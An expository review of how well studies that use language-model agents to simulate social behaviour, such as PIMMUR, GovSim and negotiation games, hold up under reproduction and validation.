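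The auditors introduced their changes in steps. Conversation alone made almost no difference to the share of balanced groups, adding personalities lowered it by 14 points, and hiding the experiment's purpose lowered it by 26. The figures seem to be cumulative, since the last one equals the total drop. If so, personalities account for about half of the decline, and agents no longer recognizing the theory can't explain all of it. The rerun also changed the measurement, using a program to classify the tone of descriptions the agents wrote instead of having them choose between a positive and a negative opinion.

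In the replication, the original claim about distortion in the telephone game came out stronger, but the introduction to *The PIMMUR Principles* still lists this distortion as an example of behavior that vanishes or reverses.

**Herding.** In the original experiment, GPT-4o mini answered a multiple-choice question and then read how many other agents had picked a different answer. In the rerun, it instead talked with those agents, which the researchers had told which answer to favor. The two designs used 2,152 questions in total on science and social situations. The odds that GPT-4o mini switched answers were 1.54 times as high after reading the count as after the conversation. For example, if it switched 30% of the time after a conversation, it would switch about 40% of the time after reading the count.

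People see counts all the time, on product reviews and under social media posts, so their effect on agents is worth testing even though the auditors object that a count isn't real interaction and makes the experiment easy to recognize. Counts test whether agents follow numbers, and conversations test whether they give in to arguments, so a smaller effect in conversation doesn't make the effect of counts an artifact.

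**Network growth.** In the original study, agents joined a network one at a time, saw how many friends each member had, and chose up to three friends. The share of agents with *k* friends fell roughly as *k*^(−α), so most had few friends and a few had very many. In the rerun, each newcomer talked to every member and wrote a one-sentence impression of each before choosing. Friend counts still followed this pattern, with an α of 2.13 compared with 1.90 in the original (95% interval for the difference −0.37 to 0.84).

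This is weaker support than it seems, because the interval includes a sizable difference and a power law is hard to rule out in a small network. The auditors used 300 agents instead of 2,500 to limit the cost of the conversations, since 300 agents need 44,850 of them and 2,500 would need more than three million.

According to the abstract, collective phenomena "often vanish or reverse" when researchers follow the principles. In these five cases, three effects became smaller, one became larger and one stayed about the same. Only the fake-news and telephone reruns isolate the effect of a single instruction, so they are the best tests of the original claims. The other three replace the task with a more natural one, which is a good way to test how far a claim extends. But a different result doesn't show that the original experiment was wrong about the situation it studied.

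### Reproducing GovSim

Three teams have repeated the GovSim study. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), the original paper, reported that only the most powerful models ever sustained the shared resource and that an extra sentence about overfishing helped groups last longer.

Curvo and colleagues reran the fishing scenario with eight of the original models, and the same models passed and failed. GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o lasted all twelve months in every run, while the other six emptied the lake within two months. The extra sentence raised survival to twelve months for GPT-3.5 and both Llama 3 models and helped Mistral-7B last longer, but it did not help either Llama 2 model. The team made only three runs per setup, and even three survivals in three runs are consistent with a true survival rate as low as 37%. The reproduction therefore confirms which models do well but leaves their reliability uncertain.

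The team then reversed the scenario, so that five housemates had to remove trash before the house became unlivable. The mathematics was the same as for the lake. The team tested eight of the models that had failed at fishing, and five succeeded in every run. Curvo and colleagues suggest that the models behave as if they were averse to losses. They also noticed that agents discussed taking turns with the trash but never with the fish, so the models' training data may have included more about sharing chores than about sharing a lake. Under either explanation, failure in the fishing scenario alone doesn't establish that a model can't cooperate.

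Another extension mixed models within a group. When one GPT-4o mini agent was placed with four DeepSeek-V3 agents, it overfished in the first month but agreed to take less after the discussion, and the group survived. When the other four agents were GPT-4-turbo, the group collapsed after about four months on average, although groups made up only of GPT-4-turbo agents had always survived. The team emphasizes that strong models can influence weak ones, but in the second case the influence came too late to prevent the collapse.

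Van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, also largely reproduced the original results and found that models trained for step-by-step reasoning did better than general models of similar size. Silverio et al. (2026), in *Reproducibility Study*, got a small reasoning model with 14 billion parameters to sustain the resource. The claim that only the largest models succeed was therefore accurate for the models of early 2024, but not for later ones.

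Silverio et al. also confirmed that the extra sentence helps, but traced most of the benefit to the number it contains rather than to the moral reasoning that the original study credited. Prompts with explicit numbers consistently did better than abstract ethical prompts across several kinds of moral and social reasoning. Rerunning the same code could not have shown that the original explanation was mostly wrong.

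### Reproducing the negotiation games

*Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (2023) proposed a set of negotiation games as a test for language models. In the basic game, six parties discuss a sports complex. They have to settle five issues, such as how much to pay neighboring cities, and the options combine into 720 possible deals. Each party has a secret score for every option and a minimum total it will accept. After 24 rounds, the first party proposes a final deal. The deal passes if it meets the minimum of at least five parties, including the two with a veto.

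García and colleagues confirmed several of the original claims, at least roughly. Models that anyone can download did slightly worse than the best commercial ones, the smallest models couldn't follow the format, and prompts that guided agents' reasoning helped. But the central claim, that the games measure cooperation, communication and negotiation, did not hold up. The team removed the other five parties and asked the first party to propose a deal on its own:

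| Setup, with GPT-4o mini | Acceptable final deals |
|---|---|
| Six agents negotiate | 80% |
| One agent, six rounds of private reasoning | 80% |
| One agent, one round of private reasoning | 90% |

Ten runs per setup are too few to show that the three are equally good, but they do show that an agent can succeed without hearing from anyone. From the public description of the game, an agent can guess, for example, that the Environmental League won't accept permanent damage to the coast. The other parties never vote, because the program accepts a deal on their behalf whenever it meets their minimum. The first party therefore only has to guess a compromise, and most of the conversation is optional. A control without interaction, which takes little compute, would have revealed this in the original study.

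Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, asked whether the games can rank models. They ran three models 20 times on each game. They also tried a simple rule in which each party in turn adjusts the current deal, one issue at a time, until it meets that party's minimum. The table gives the percentage of acceptable final deals.

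| Game | GPT-4o mini | Mistral-Small | Qwen2.5-72B | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 55 | 80 | 85 | 63 |
| Game 1 | 35 | 25 | 80 | 79 |
| Game 2 | 15 | 40 | 30 | 68 |
| Game 3 | 55 | 0 | 80 | 83 |

Mistral-Small nearly matched Qwen2.5-72B in the base game but never reached an acceptable deal in Game 3. Depending on the game it used, a team that tested only one could report that the two models negotiate equally well or that one can't negotiate at all. The simple rule did about as well as the best model in Games 1 and 3 and better than all three models in Game 2. The original study included a similar rule that scored lower, but Pollo and colleagues couldn't rebuild it because its code wasn't available and the paper didn't define the order in which parties should consider the issues.

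Results also depended on the prompt's components. Pollo and colleagues tested all 16 combinations of four optional reasoning steps in the prompt. GPT-4o mini's success rate ranged from 5% to 65%, while Qwen2.5-72B's stayed between 80% and 95%. The measured gap between the two models would therefore depend heavily on which combination a team picked.

The original study also reported that greedy and hostile agents harm the group. Pollo and colleagues consider this claim confirmed, but their figures are mixed. Agreement fell when the first party was greedy. When a different party was greedy, agreement rose from 55% to 80% with GPT-4o mini and from 85% to 95% with Qwen2.5-72B. In the original study, it had fallen from 81% to 57%. GPT-4o mini groups that included an agent trying to prevent a deal reached one in 90% of runs, up from 55%. The agents did follow their instructions, since greedy ones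 raised their own scores, but the effect on the group depended on the model.

Both teams found faults in the code. The most serious one affected the measure of how often agents reveal secrets. If a model forgot a formatting tag, the program showed its private notes to every other agent, which counted as a leak. Pollo and colleagues found that such errors caused most of the leaks in their runs. The two reproductions also disagree on the number of acceptable deals in the base game, which doesn't depend on chance or on a model. García and colleagues count 77, while Pollo and colleagues count 55, as in the original study. The difference may come from a line of code that lowers the first party's minimum by ten points, a reduction that Pollo and colleagues decided not to apply. Reproductions therefore need to be checked as carefully as original studies.

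### What reviews found about validation

Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 papers that used generative agents to simulate human social behavior. In 22 of them, the main evidence was subjective, such as ratings of how believable the agents seemed or a general resemblance to known social patterns, and 15 of those had no other evidence. Most studies reported a single run. Roughly half made some objective comparison with outside evidence, which the reviewers count as progress over older simulations, but the comparison often did not test what the study was about. For example, matching the writing style of real posts does little to validate a simulation of how a platform's algorithm affects sharing. One person classified all 35 papers, so another reader might get slightly different counts.

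Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, reviewed 21 studies to see whether the agents varied as much as people do. Most of the studies compared their results with some real data, but fewer than half examined variation. Most of those that did found that agents varied less than people. In a number-guessing game, for instance, GPT-4 chose the most popular human answers (33, 50 and 66) but rarely anything else.

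A simulation can get the average right and still go wrong because its agents vary too little, as a version of a classic model by the sociologist Mark Granovetter shows. Suppose each of the twenty villagers will keep to a water limit once a certain number of others do, and each has a different threshold, from 0 to 19. The villager with 0 starts, the one with 1 follows, and eventually everyone keeps to the limit. If all twenty instead have the average threshold, 9.5, nobody does, because nobody will go first. Wu and colleagues recommend that researchers report variation alongside averages, and make only broad claims about group patterns if their agents vary too little.

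The reviews cover different papers and count different things, so their figures for how often studies use real data are hard to compare. The share is about a third in the PIMMUR audit, roughly half according to Larooij and Törnberg, and most studies according to Wu and colleagues. The audit, for example, counts only data from real societies, and it has by far the largest sample.

### Are the problems solvable?

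Anthis, Liu and colleagues defend the method in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025). One of them, Michael Bernstein, also worked on Smallville. They concede that results so far have been limited, and name five challenges: too little diversity, bias, a tendency to say what the user wants to hear, reasoning that differs from human reasoning even when the answers match, and poor performance in new situations. They argue that researchers can address all five by giving models much richer descriptions of the people they simulate, training them on social science data, and testing them repeatedly as they improve. For now, they consider simulations good enough for pilot studies and exploration.

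Larooij and Törnberg are more doubtful. They think the problem goes beyond researchers' carelessness, because nobody yet knows how to calibrate such agents against real populations. A language model is also too complicated to serve as a transparent model of a social mechanism. They do agree that simulations can help in the early stages of developing a theory.

Wu and colleagues distinguish problems in how researchers use the models from limits of the models themselves. Many of the faults in this section are of the first kind. A team can fix them by deleting a leading instruction, adding a control without interaction, publishing its prompts and making more runs, and the reproductions show that a few students with a modest budget can find such faults. The optimism of Anthis and colleagues seems justified for these problems.

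It is harder to keep models from recognizing the experiment. Better models solve the fishing problem more often, but they may also be more likely to recognize it. The PIMMUR auditors suggest using models trained only on historical text, such as Talkie-13B, which its makers describe as a language model from 1930. Such a model can't have been trained on descriptions of later experiments, but it would be a poor stand-in for people in 2026. The auditors offer no way to remove what a model has already learned. Anthis and colleagues' main proposals, richer descriptions and more social science data, could make it easier for a model to recognize what a study is about.
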